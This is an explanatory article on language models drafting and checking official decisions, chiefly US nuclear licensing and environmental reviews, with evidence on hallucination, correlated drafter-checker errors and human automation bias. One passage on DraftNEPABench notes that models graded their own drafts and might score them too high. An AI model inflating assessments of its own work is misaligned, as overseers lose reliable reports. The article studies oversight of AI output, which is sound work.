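# When the same AI drafts an official decision and helps review it

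## What does it mean for one AI to draft and review the same decision?

A determination is an official decision with consequences for someone, together with the document that justifies it. Examples include a building permit, a reactor licence, a court order and an insurer's refusal to pay for an operation. Traditionally, one person writes the document and another, usually more senior, reads it, corrects it and signs it. The person who signs is the reviewer of record, the human who answers for the determination if it is wrong.

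Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, now do part of the work of both drafting and reviewing official decisions. The drafter is the person or model that writes the first full version of the document. A checker is an AI system that examines the draft for errors before or while the reviewer of record reads it. Agencies, applicants, clinicians, insurers and courts have begun to use models for drafting or checking, and some use them for both, though a human still signs the decision.

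People accept the extra work of a second reader because that reader is supposed to see what the author missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, makes the point that peer review, double-blind evaluation and independent audits lose their value once the biases behind the work also shape the judgement of it. Whether an AI checker is separate enough from an AI drafter depends on where the two came from and what each had to work with, and "the same AI" covers several different cases.

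### How a model drafts from documents

The facts about a particular site are in the applicant's files, and a model can't be expected to contain them, so drafting tools rely on retrieval. Software converts the files to plain text, cuts the text into chunks, and indexes each chunk by its meaning. For each section of the new document, the tool finds the chunks that best match that section's instructions and passes them to the model, which uses them to write the section, often with citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) briefly describes this pairing of a retriever with a text generator.

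The model often works from fragments of its source documents. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, tested a Microsoft drafting tool at Idaho National Laboratory on one chapter of a nuclear safety document. Their standard settings used chunks of 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and took at most four matching chunks from any one source document, plus a neighbouring chunk for context. Changing the settings changed the draft. With no overlap between chunks, the draft covered the reactor building well but did not reliably reach the cooling systems. With chunks of 2,400 tokens, it repeated the reactor building section almost word for word.

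A hallucination is a statement by a language model that its sources do not support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first stage a model learns the patterns of language, but some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern. The paper's analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. Later training ought to teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to rank models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

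Retrieval reduces hallucination by giving the model the right fact, but does not eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues point out that the scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds no clear answer. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, find that models still frequently add unsupported or contradictory statements when they have the relevant text. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asked 35 freely downloadable models about things that appear nowhere in the documents supplied. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time. Only 11 of the models could handle 200,000 tokens, and at that length all of them invented answers more than 10% of the time. These were trick questions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are not error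 rates for an ordinary sentence in a permit drafted today. The increase with length is more relevant, since permit files are long.

A model's citation tells the reader where to look, but it is weak evidence that the statement beside it came from that source. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?*, a model can produce a statement from what it learned in training and then attach a reference that looks right, or even is right, but had no influence on the statement.

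### Three arrangements

The drafter and the checker are closest when one tool contains both, as in the Microsoft tool at Idaho. It divides the work among agents, which are copies of a language model with separate instructions. One agent coordinates, and others search the files, write and review. Sinha Roy and colleagues ran the tool with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the only model that generated text, and linked it to a shared document library and an industry template. The reviewing agent is therefore nearly the same as the writing agent, apart from its instructions. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) mentions plans for another "reviewing agent", which would test AI-generated licensing documents against the nuclear regulator's guidance.

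An agency can also use one AI tool to draft and a separate one to check. Even if the two come from different vendors, they may run on the same underlying model, possibly without the staff knowing. They are also likely to draw on the same internal files. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* that in the federal AI projects they surveyed, each agency builds only for its own staff and documents.

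In the third arrangement, two organisations use AI on the same file. The applicant uses it to prepare the application, and the regulator uses it to examine the application. Dave and colleagues propose a protocol for this and tried it on a mock review. Each side's agents keep private sources, and only what a side chooses to disclose enters the shared official record. Agents may draft, but a binding act, such as a formal demand for more information, needs a named human's signature. In principle, this is the most independent of the arrangements, because the two organisations want different things. But the regulator's checker may not have the design document it needs to test a figure in the application, and if both organisations license the same model, that model both drafts and checks the application despite their opposed interests.

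### How much drafter and checker share

The drafter and reviewer are most closely related in same-session review, where someone asks the model that has just written the draft to look for mistakes while the whole conversation is still part of its input. In fresh-session review, the same model checks the draft in a new session, without access to the conversation in which it wrote it. The model still has the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds), so whatever tendencies produced an error in the draft are still present.

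A different model from the same developer has different weights but probably shares much of the same training text. The evidence for this is indirect because developers rarely publish what they train on. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared models' scores on a million text samples as a clue to their training data, and found that the scores of three successive Qwen generations were closer to one another than those of other models.

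Using another developer's model for the review further weakens the connection between drafter and reviewer but does not remove it. Song notes that a different developer does not guarantee different training data. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) starts from the observation that developers scrape the internet for text and that their collections often overlap. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) describes the major model families as trained on similar mixtures of web pages, code and curated text. Neither paper measures the overlap between today's commercial models.

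| Checker's relation to the drafter | Conversation | Weights | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same session | shared | shared | shared |
| Same model, new session | separate | shared | shared |
| Another model, same developer | separate | different | probably much in common |
| Another developer's model | separate | different | some in common |

Experiments are needed to measure how much each step down this table reduces correlated errors, which are mistakes that two reviewers make on the same items more often than they would by chance.

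The table leaves out everything that the models share when they are used. Two unrelated models can work from the same source documents, template and prompts. If the agency's template has no line for test pressure, the drafter may omit it, and a checker that works from the template will not notice the omission. The models can also share errors made when documents are converted to text. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 systems on turning page images into text, tables and formulas. The average score was 63.84 out of 100 across clean pages, digitally degraded ones and photographs or screenshots, and the best was 79.69. The failures included wrong numbers, but the score also covers table structure and formulas, so it does not measure how often digits were misread. Once a digit is wrong in the converted text, replacing the checker with a rival company's model does not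 help, though giving the existing checker the original page might.

### One wrong number, followed through

Suppose a company wants a permit to run experiments in a sealed building. Its engineers' design document sets a leak limit of 40 litres of air a minute at test pressure. An AI drafts the permit with a limit of 60 but cites the correct page of the design document. A building that leaks 50 litres a minute would then satisfy the permit even though it fails the engineers' limit.

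Something very similar happened in the Idaho test. The design limit was 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the Microsoft tool wrote 10,500. Sinha Roy and colleagues found no support for that figure in any source document. Two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the correct figure from the same prompt. This result covers only one section of one chapter, but it fits the general expectation that better models make fewer such errors.

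The 60 could have come from several places, and who can catch the error depends on which one. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with numbers that software extracts from scientific papers, sorts errors by the stage at which they enter. A value can already be wrong in the source, be damaged in conversion, be attached to the wrong object, lose the condition under which it holds, or be mishandled in a change of units. In one early version of that project's own software, the unit label changed but the number did not. The 60 may be a misread 40, or it may be the limit for an adjoining building, one row down in the same table. It may also have no source at all, like the revenue figure in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) that a model gave as $2,949 million when the company's filing had $2,977 million.

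The drafter has the earliest chance to catch the mistake. A tool can compare each number with the retrieved chunk before it finishes the section, which should expose the mistake if the chunk contains the 40. But if conversion has already turned the 40 into a 60, the wrong number will match the chunk. The same can happen if retrieval returned only the row for the adjoining building, without its label. If a later section then uses the 60 to calculate how much gas could reach the site fence, the permit will be wrong in two places that agree with each other. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* records this kind of cascade, in which one bad input makes several later statements wrong.

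The errors a checker can catch depend on what it is given. With only the draft, it can test whether the 60 is plausible and consistent with the rest of the draft, and the 60 passes both tests. With the draft and the drafter's chunks, it can catch a number that isn't in the chunks, but a misread digit will look correct. With the original design document, it can catch any of these errors, unless the engineers wrote the wrong limit.

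Even with the right passage, a checker is likely but not certain to succeed. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a sentence from a scientific paper and the passage it cited. In their reasoning modes, the models separated correct from incorrect citations about 95 to 98% of the time. For altered numbers, they scored 0.73 to 0.87 on F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms and reaches 1 when there are none. Some of that shortfall came from models that noticed an error but put it in the wrong category. Models also tended to silently correct wrong names and garbled technical terms before judging the sentence, so they missed those errors. The models were given the right passage every time, whereas a checker in the permit case has to find it or, on the regulator's side of a shared file, ask the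 applicant for it.

The remaining check is the reviewer of record, who can open the design document at the cited page and see the 40 in about a minute. She may also know similar buildings and think 60 is high. She can telephone the company's engineers, so she is the best placed of the three to discover an error in the design document itself. But the draft may contain hundreds of figures, and nothing distinguishes this one, because the prose is fluent, the citation leads to a real page, and the checker has flagged nothing. People also tend to go along with a machine's output (automation bias) and to keep their later judgements close to the first number they see (anchoring).

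Whether the 60 ends up in a signed permit depends on how a finished draft affects the human who reviews it, and on how sharing training or documents with the drafter affects the checker. These effects interact, because a reviewer who sees that the checker found no problems may have less reason to open the design document.

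## Where do permit applicants and regulators already use AI on both sides?

In American nuclear licensing, both the companies that apply for licences and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which grants them, have started to use language models and have published some detail about it. An applicant sends the NRC a safety analysis of the proposed reactor, NRC staff ask formal questions about it, and the NRC then writes a safety evaluation to justify its decision.

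The exchange is slow and expensive. According to Dave and colleagues, NuScale Power spent more than $500 million and two million labour hours on its application for a single reactor design, and the review generated about 4,000 formal questions. Sinha Roy and colleagues put the NRC's share of that work at more than 250,000 staff hours and about two million pages of documents. A presidential order of May 2025 now caps the review of a new reactor at 18 months. The NRC is still rewriting its rules to speed up approvals, and its chairman expects the work to run well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Both sides therefore have a strong reason to look for ways to save time.

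### Gordian: 208 pages in a day

In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy announced that Gordian, a drafting tool made by Everstar, had generated a 208-page licensing document in one day. The department says a team typically needs four to six weeks for the same task.

That task was narrower than writing an application. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the 208 pages made up one chapter, and Gordian had to convert existing material into a new format. Developers can test a demonstration reactor under the Energy Department's authority, with a safety analysis in the department's format. For commercial use they need an NRC licence, and the NRC wants the material arranged differently. The team gave Gordian three safety documents written by experts, the NRC's document archive and the federal regulations. The reactor was a generic gas-cooled design that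 exists only on paper. Such conversions may become common, because in October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors build on earlier authorisations of the same design by the Energy Department or the Department of War.

An expert who reviewed the chapter called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The Energy Department's spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian did not always distinguish a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs at up to 700 degrees and its safety limit is 800. If a draft swaps the two, a checker that only looks for each number in the source will pass it, because both numbers appear there with the right units and for the right coolant.

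Gordian already does some checking of its own through "skill modules", which are expert-written instructions that require a citation for each claim and include self-check routines. Those routines apparently did not catch the confusion between limits and ranges. The tool also listed information that an NRC application would need but the source documents lacked, which is useful to a reviewer whatever the quality of the prose. Neither the department nor Nuclear News reports how many errors the expert found or how long the expert's review took, so the saving of several weeks covers only drafting.

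The department intends to use AI for first drafts and to move its experts from writing to refining and reviewing. It also plans more automated checking. The "reviewing agent" would check whether an AI-generated document is ready to submit, a separate tool would record and resolve discrepancies, and a scoring rubric would give Gordian's output a confidence grade. A human expert might therefore open a draft that the agent had already passed and the rubric had already graded.

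### What the experts found at Idaho

The Idaho National Laboratory's test of Microsoft's drafting tool is more informative than the Gordian test because Sinha Roy and colleagues published the errors. The wrong leak limit in the previous section came from this test. The tool drafted the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for DOME, a facility in an old experimental reactor's containment building where companies will test reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. The team assumed that DOME would host a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The chapter was a test draft under the Energy Department's rules, and nobody submitted it as an application.

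The team gave the Microsoft tool, ChatGPT and Claude the same prompt for one section, on the facility's major structures, and scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |

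These are the team's own judgements of a single section, so they give only a rough ranking of the tools. The team took points off the Microsoft tool for factual correctness because it gave the leak limit as 10,500 instead of 5,500. For technical detail, the team compared how the tools covered the reactor's emergency shutdown system. ChatGPT left it out, the Microsoft tool described it in general terms, and Claude gave specifics.

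Claude's winning passage describes a shutdown that requires two out of four channels to agree, but places three channels, A, B and C, in separate racks. The fourth channel may be somewhere else, or the unfinished design documents may disagree with each other. Sinha Roy and colleagues do not comment on this. A reviewer of a real application would want to ask about it, but the passage is so fluent and dense that the question is easy to miss.

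Nuclear safety analysts then read the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. It included emergency core cooling systems and boric acid control, which operators of water-cooled reactors use to slow the nuclear reaction. Both belong to other kinds of reactor, and neither was a credited feature of this design. One analyst objected to a power of 600 megawatts, thirty times what DOME can host, and guessed that the tool was generalising from larger gas-cooled reactors. The chapter also discussed hydrogen production, for no obvious reason. In each case the model seems to have replaced the facts of this design with details typical of nuclear plants.

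The analysts also complained about wordiness and about sections that described what they should contain instead of containing it. Many of the numbers they expected were missing, partly because the hypothetical reactor's engineers had not settled some values and partly because the software that indexed the source files could not process tables or images. Some passages still contained instructions from the prompt, first-person comments and fragments of conversation between the tool's agents. The agents had a limited number of turns, so the software sometimes cut them off mid-discussion and put the result into the document.

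The study is not enough to conclude that AI review does not work, even though these errors got past the tool's reviewing agent. The tool's feature for validating a full document, which should compare sections with one another, was not working at the time, and the limit on turns may have cut the reviewing agent short. Sinha Roy and colleagues also do not report how many errors the reviewing agent corrected before the analysts saw the text. A working checker might have caught most of the remaining errors or few of them.

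The study provides less evidence about human review than it first seems to. An analyst could spot the 600 megawatt error from general knowledge. The 10,500 figure looks plausible, and it appears in the comparison between models, where the team had the source at hand, but not in the analysts' published comments. We can't conclude that the analysts missed it, because the study does not establish that the chapter they read contained the same figure.

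The analysts estimated that the draft would save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. Nobody timed them or wrote a version by hand for comparison. The team also could not compare the draft section by section with the approved safety analysis for DOME, because that analysis follows an older template. I would still take the estimate seriously as the opinion of people who do this work, especially since the draft they judged was visibly flawed and newer models do better.

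The Energy Department's March announcement applies the 50% figure more broadly, citing a recent study for AI's potential to halve both the time spent writing documents and the time regulators spend reviewing them. The summary of the evaluation plan by Sinha Roy and colleagues uses nearly the same words, but to express a hope about the whole digital system, not a result. To test acceptance by a regulator, the plan proposes that department staff carry out a mock review using the criteria they apply to real submissions. The February study included no mock review, so it offers no evidence about review time.

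### SimplifAI and the sorting of applications

The NRC launched its own chatbot, SimplifAI, in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and bases its answers on NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Staff can also use "companions", versions of the tool for particular jobs. Each has standing instructions, a curated collection of documents and ready-made prompts.

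The best-described companions help with power uprates, in which the owner of an existing reactor asks permission to run it at a higher output. Nakanishi explains in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* that such a review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 technical branches of the NRC, which wants to finish each review in less than 12 months. One companion helps the project manager who runs the review by summarising the plant, preparing material for the first meeting and checking whether the application contains the required elements.

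The same companion can help decide how closely the NRC reviews each part of the application, under a graded approach the NRC is introducing. A ready-made prompt instructs the companion to sort every numbered technical section into bin 1, 2 or 3 using the NRC's written criteria, and to list the reason and criterion for each choice in a table.

Sorting influences how closely people review each section. Suppose an applicant reports that a change in containment pressure is within existing limits when it is slightly above them. The companion assigns the section the lightest review and gives the applicant's statement as its reason. A project manager who checks the table against the application will find that they match, and the specialist who would have recalculated the pressure may never examine that section.

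If the companion sends a harmless section for deep review, a specialist loses some time and will probably say so, but no one complains about a section that gets too little review, at least until something goes wrong at the plant. The table of reasons and criteria gives the project manager a fair chance to catch a bad choice, and people sorting 120 areas by hand would also make mistakes. Nakanishi shows the result for a sample application but doesn't report how often the companion and an experienced reviewer agree.

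A second companion, for technical reviewers, compares an application with precedents, checks it against questions the NRC has asked in the past and extracts the relevant parts of the plant's existing licence. Staff have been testing its prompts on current applications. Past questions help reviewers find omissions that applicants make repeatedly, but they are a poor guide to problems that no earlier application had, so a reviewer who starts from the companion's list still has to look beyond it. Nakanishi states as a principle that the companions assist staff and that a human stays in the loop.

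### What the NRC has deployed since

The NRC's public inventory, *How We Are Using AI*, had four entries in January 2026. SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot assistant were in use. A trial of ChatGPT and Gemini and a shared government service that gives access to several models were not yet deployed. The NRC has more uses for AI than the four entries suggest, because it groups many under each one. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told FedScoop in March that most of these uses were still pilots.

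Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists further uses that the agency has under way or in development: reviews of power uprates, licence renewals and repeat reactor designs, environmental reviews, support for rulemaking and the writing of first drafts. A separate NRC presentation adds trials of AI agents and acceptance reviews, in which staff decide whether an application is complete enough to examine. By June, Sall was saying that AI had shortened licensing reviews, and Graham's report (2026) was headlined *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. Reviews could be shorter because staff find documents faster or because they examine less, and the elapsed time alone doesn't show which.

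In September the NRC was preparing a new AI strategy for 2027 and beyond. Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, reports that the agency plans to measure success by reduced administrative work and faster access to information rather than by the number of tools. Caroline Carusone, who became chief AI officer in June, said the NRC must do this without compromising the quality or independence of its decisions. The measures she described do not include error rates.

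Carusone also named rulemaking as an area where the NRC is exploring AI. A mistake in a rule matters more than one in an individual licence, because it affects every application that follows, and a checker that works from the rule will enforce the mistake. "Support for rulemaking" could mean sorting public comments or writing the rule itself, and neither Carusone nor Flanders describes an AI drafting a rule's text.

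### Environmental reviews

Federal agencies face a similar paperwork problem under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which often requires an environmental impact statement before a major project can go ahead. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is developing PermitAI, a set of AI tools for this work. The Energy Department's Office of Policy funds the project, which builds on a large collection of past reviews, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and PNNL test AI agents on NEPA drafting work*.

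PNNL and OpenAI built a test of how well AI agents write sections of these statements. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes 102 drafting tasks from 22 published statements. Nineteen experts wrote instructions and a marking scheme for each task. A typical section is about 1,270 words long and draws on six reference documents. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, all originally made for programming. Each agent planned the task, read the references, wrote the section and then checked its own work for completeness, which is a form of same-session review.

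The same three models scored the drafts, from 1 for major flaws to 5 for a fully correct and complete section. A model could therefore score its own draft, and might score it too high. Acharya and colleagues reduced that risk by using several judges, giving them the experts' marking scheme and the published section as a reference answer, and comparing their scores with those of human experts. An agency reviewing a new project has no published section to compare with, so even a good result for these judges would not apply directly to a checker in a real review.

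The agents did better than the same models with simple retrieval, but still had room for improvement. In OpenAI's account, the experts found that agents could save one to five hours per subsection, up to roughly 15% of drafting time. That is far below the Idaho estimate, even though the agents used newer models and their instructions listed the references to use and the information to include, which a working drafter would not always have. Different documents and ways of estimating may account for much of the gap, but it is still a reason not to treat 50% as a general figure for AI drafting.

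PNNL (2026) presents the work as help for federal agencies, but project sponsors will also draft impact statements. In the past, agency staff or their contractors wrote most of them. Acharya and colleagues note that many agencies now have, or are developing, procedures for reviewing statements written by a project's sponsor, and they expect the practice to grow. A sponsor can use the same commercial agents as the agency. Agency staff would then start from a finished draft by someone who wants the project approved, and might well use an AI to read it.

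### Has one model worked on both sides?

There appears to be no documented case in which one model both drafted a real application and reviewed it for the regulator. The known overlaps are in tests. At Idaho, GPT-4o ran both the writing agent and the reviewing agent on a draft that was never submitted. In DraftNEPABench, the same models wrote and graded new versions of sections from environmental impact statements that agencies had already published.

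So far, the overlap between applicants and the NRC is in their AI suppliers. SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model, as did Microsoft's tool at Idaho, though FedScoop does not name SimplifAI's version. The Energy Department does not identify the model inside Gordian, which runs on Microsoft's cloud. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC as a collaborator in the Gordian test, but the department's own announcement does not. Owners of most of the 94 existing US reactors have accepted offers to bring AI into operations this year, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). These companies file for power uprates, but using an AI assistant at a plant is not evidence of using one to write an application.

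An applicant and its regulator may soon use the same AI. Lacich's *AI For Permitting*, a presentation to the NRC by Microsoft and the Idaho laboratory, presents one product for drafting applications and checking them before submission, and suggests that the product would also help regulators find problems faster. Two of the planned pilots would involve applications to the NRC, one to renew the licence for Idaho State University's small reactor and one to license a microreactor made by the company Radiant. If the applicant drafted with that product and NRC staff used SimplifAI on the application, the two might share a model without anyone having planned it.

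Even if the Energy Department's planned reviewing agent and the NRC's companion ran on different models, their checks would overlap. The agent would test drafts against NRC guidance, and the companion checks applications for required elements. An applicant who revises a draft until the agent finds nothing missing will submit a more complete application, which saves everyone a round of questions. But the companion will then probably find nothing missing either, so its check will add little to what the applicant already knew.

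Dave and colleagues propose connecting the two sides' agents directly. They project that their protocol would cut a review from 42 months to 15 and reduce its cost by 50 to 77%, from a baseline of $89 million that they reconstructed from NRC records and other data. They estimate that a review would take 21 months if each side used AI separately. A pilot supports these projections, but no actual licence has gone through the process. The case for the protocol rests partly on an analysis of more than 1,200 documents. Dave (2026) concludes from it, in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, that 95% of interactions between the NRC and applicants involved no blocking issue. This suggests that many interactions are routine and that agents could handle them. But staff often learn that a question was routine only when they see the answer, and the value of the review lies largely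 in the 5% of interactions that did involve a blocking issue.

### The argument over AI in nuclear licensing

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, reject the whole approach, arguing that it mistakes the purpose of licensing. In their view, the documents matter because writing them makes the people responsible for a reactor work out what could go wrong, compare designs and explain why the plant is safe. If a model writes the explanation, the company can end up with the document without understanding the plant's safety.

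They also doubt that review can fix the drafts. A model can produce text that looks compliant but contains subtle errors or omissions, which automation bias makes harder to catch. They expect that reviewing carefully enough to overcome that bias would take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools, and a NASA report that found no evidence that language models can properly generate the arguments in a safety case. Their other objections concern security, including the risk of sensitive nuclear data leaking through AI companies' systems.

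The Energy Department and the developers do not seem to have answered this critique directly, but their public statements present a different view of the work. The department describes a process in which experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. In the case of Gordian, experts had already written the underlying safety analyses, and the tool rearranged the engineers' reasoning. The department's spokesperson attributed the gaps in the output to unfinished source documents and argued that, by finding missing or inconsistent information, the tool could expose problems that survive several rounds of human review. Lacich accepts in the presentation that AI in regulation needs strict validation, and proposes that experts ask the questions a regulator would ask and measure error rates.

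Part of Guerra and Khlaaf's critique of AI's accuracy is out of date. It relies on scores from models such as GPT-4o, which two newer models easily beat on factual correctness at Idaho. The limited evidence on time mostly goes against them too. The Idaho analysts and the NEPA experts both expected AI to save time, but these were estimates, and the programmers in the 2025 trial had also believed that AI was making them faster.

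Their argument about understanding is harder to answer. The department's reply works for Gordian because the analysis already existed, but it works less well for Idaho, where the team that ran the tool included no nuclear safety specialists. Sinha Roy and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the savings did not depend on scarce experts. Guerra and Khlaaf would see it as the problem, because nobody who produced the draft could have defended it, and all the understanding would have to come from whoever reviewed it.

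The outcome then depends on how well experts review a draft they did not write. Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, told a symposium in March that staff are "always validating, always looking at the outputs", FedScoop reported. The Idaho analysts reviewed the chapter closely, but their comments show they knew an AI had written it, and its leftover prompts and first-person remarks gave them good reason to be suspicious. If a newer model produced a cleaner draft, and the previous dozen had turned out to be fine, a reviewer would have much less reason to check it against the source documents.

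## How does an AI draft change what a human reviewer does?

A reviewer who is given a finished draft has to decide whether its answer is good enough instead of working out her own, and that decision can go wrong in three ways. Suppose the draft permit sets a leak limit of 60 litres a minute, but the engineers' document has 40. She may accept the 60 without opening the document because software produced it. This is automation bias, which also covers missing a problem because the software missed it. She may think 60 is too loose but stay close to it and propose 55, which is anchoring. Or she may be fairly sure the limit is wrong but let it stand, because changing it means redoing a calculation and defending the change in writing. The burden of proof has then shifted from the draft's author, who had to justify its claims, to the reviewer, who must justify departing from it.

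Warning reviewers not to trust the software too much might help against automation bias, but it doesn't help a reviewer who already doubts its number and has no time to recalculate it.

### Automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did much of the early work on automation bias in the 1990s, using flight simulators. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the automated aid did not point out, and errors of commission when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or even when other information contradicts it.

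In one experiment, 80 students flew a simple simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The students knew that their gauges were always right and that the aid might not be. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events on average, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

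The aid still improved performance overall, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. The students underrated it, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. A person can therefore underrate a tool and still rely on it, so a reviewer's claim that she doesn't really trust the software is weak evidence of how she uses it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

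Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

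Skitka found that 48 pairs of students did no better than 48 students working alone. In each pair, the co-pilot shared the monitoring but also had arithmetic problems to do, like a supervisor who countersigns between other tasks. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on errors of omission.

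The best-known recent experiment is in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system some credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

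| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion correct | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The left-hand column shows how radiologists did with a correct suggestion, not how they did alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse they do with a wrong suggestion than with none. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen in a working clinic.

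Experience may protect people better than the table suggests. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, including some where the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the safest conclusion from the two experiments is that expertise helps by an unknown amount.

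Some of the effects on reviewers have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Senior officials have always signed drafts by junior staff, and presumably missed some of the errors. For an agency deciding whether to adopt a drafting tool, the useful comparison is between reviewing an AI's draft and reviewing a colleague's, but most experiments on automation bias compare an AI's suggestion with no suggestion.

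### Anchoring, from one number to a whole draft

For their original demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to guess the actual percentage. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

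Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found a similar effect among legal professionals. In one experiment in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), German lawyers read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice to set the prosecutor's demand. The experimenters had loaded the dice so that the demand was always either three or nine months. The lawyers gave an average sentence of about five months after the low roll and about eight after the high one, even though they had rolled the dice themselves.

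A written draft resembles these experiments only in part. People anchor only when they are uncertain, and a reviewer can look up many of the figures in a permit. Once she has seen the 40 in the design document, she won't compromise on 50. Anchoring should be stronger on matters that no document settles, such as how large a safety margin to require, how often to inspect, or how heavy a fine should be.

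A competent draft also differs from a roll of the dice because it contains a lot of information about the case. If a drafter is usually right, a reviewer who moves only slightly from its figures is being sensible, so a final decision that stays close to the draft does not by itself show bias. The Dratsch experiment is similarly ambiguous, because a radiologist who moves towards the suggested category may have stopped looking at the image, or may have looked carefully and let the suggestion influence a borderline judgement.

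In another respect, a draft influences a reviewer more than a number does. It determines which issues get a heading, which precedents appear and what the permit conditions cover. A reviewer who improves it paragraph by paragraph may never ask whether she would have organised the decision around those issues. This wider kind of anchoring is plausible, but the wheel and dice experiments did not test it.

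The nearest evidence on whole texts comes from a study of editing, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), which paid researchers to prepare abstracts for a mock conference. When the researchers did not know who had written an abstract, they made fewer changes to AI-generated ones than to human-written ones, except that those with doctorates edited the AI's text more extensively. The researchers also found the AI's text more readable. The conference's reviewers accepted both kinds at similar rates, so the AI's abstracts may simply have needed less work. But readability is a poor guide to whether a leak limit is right, and if it leads reviewers to make fewer changes, more errors will remain in a fluent draft.

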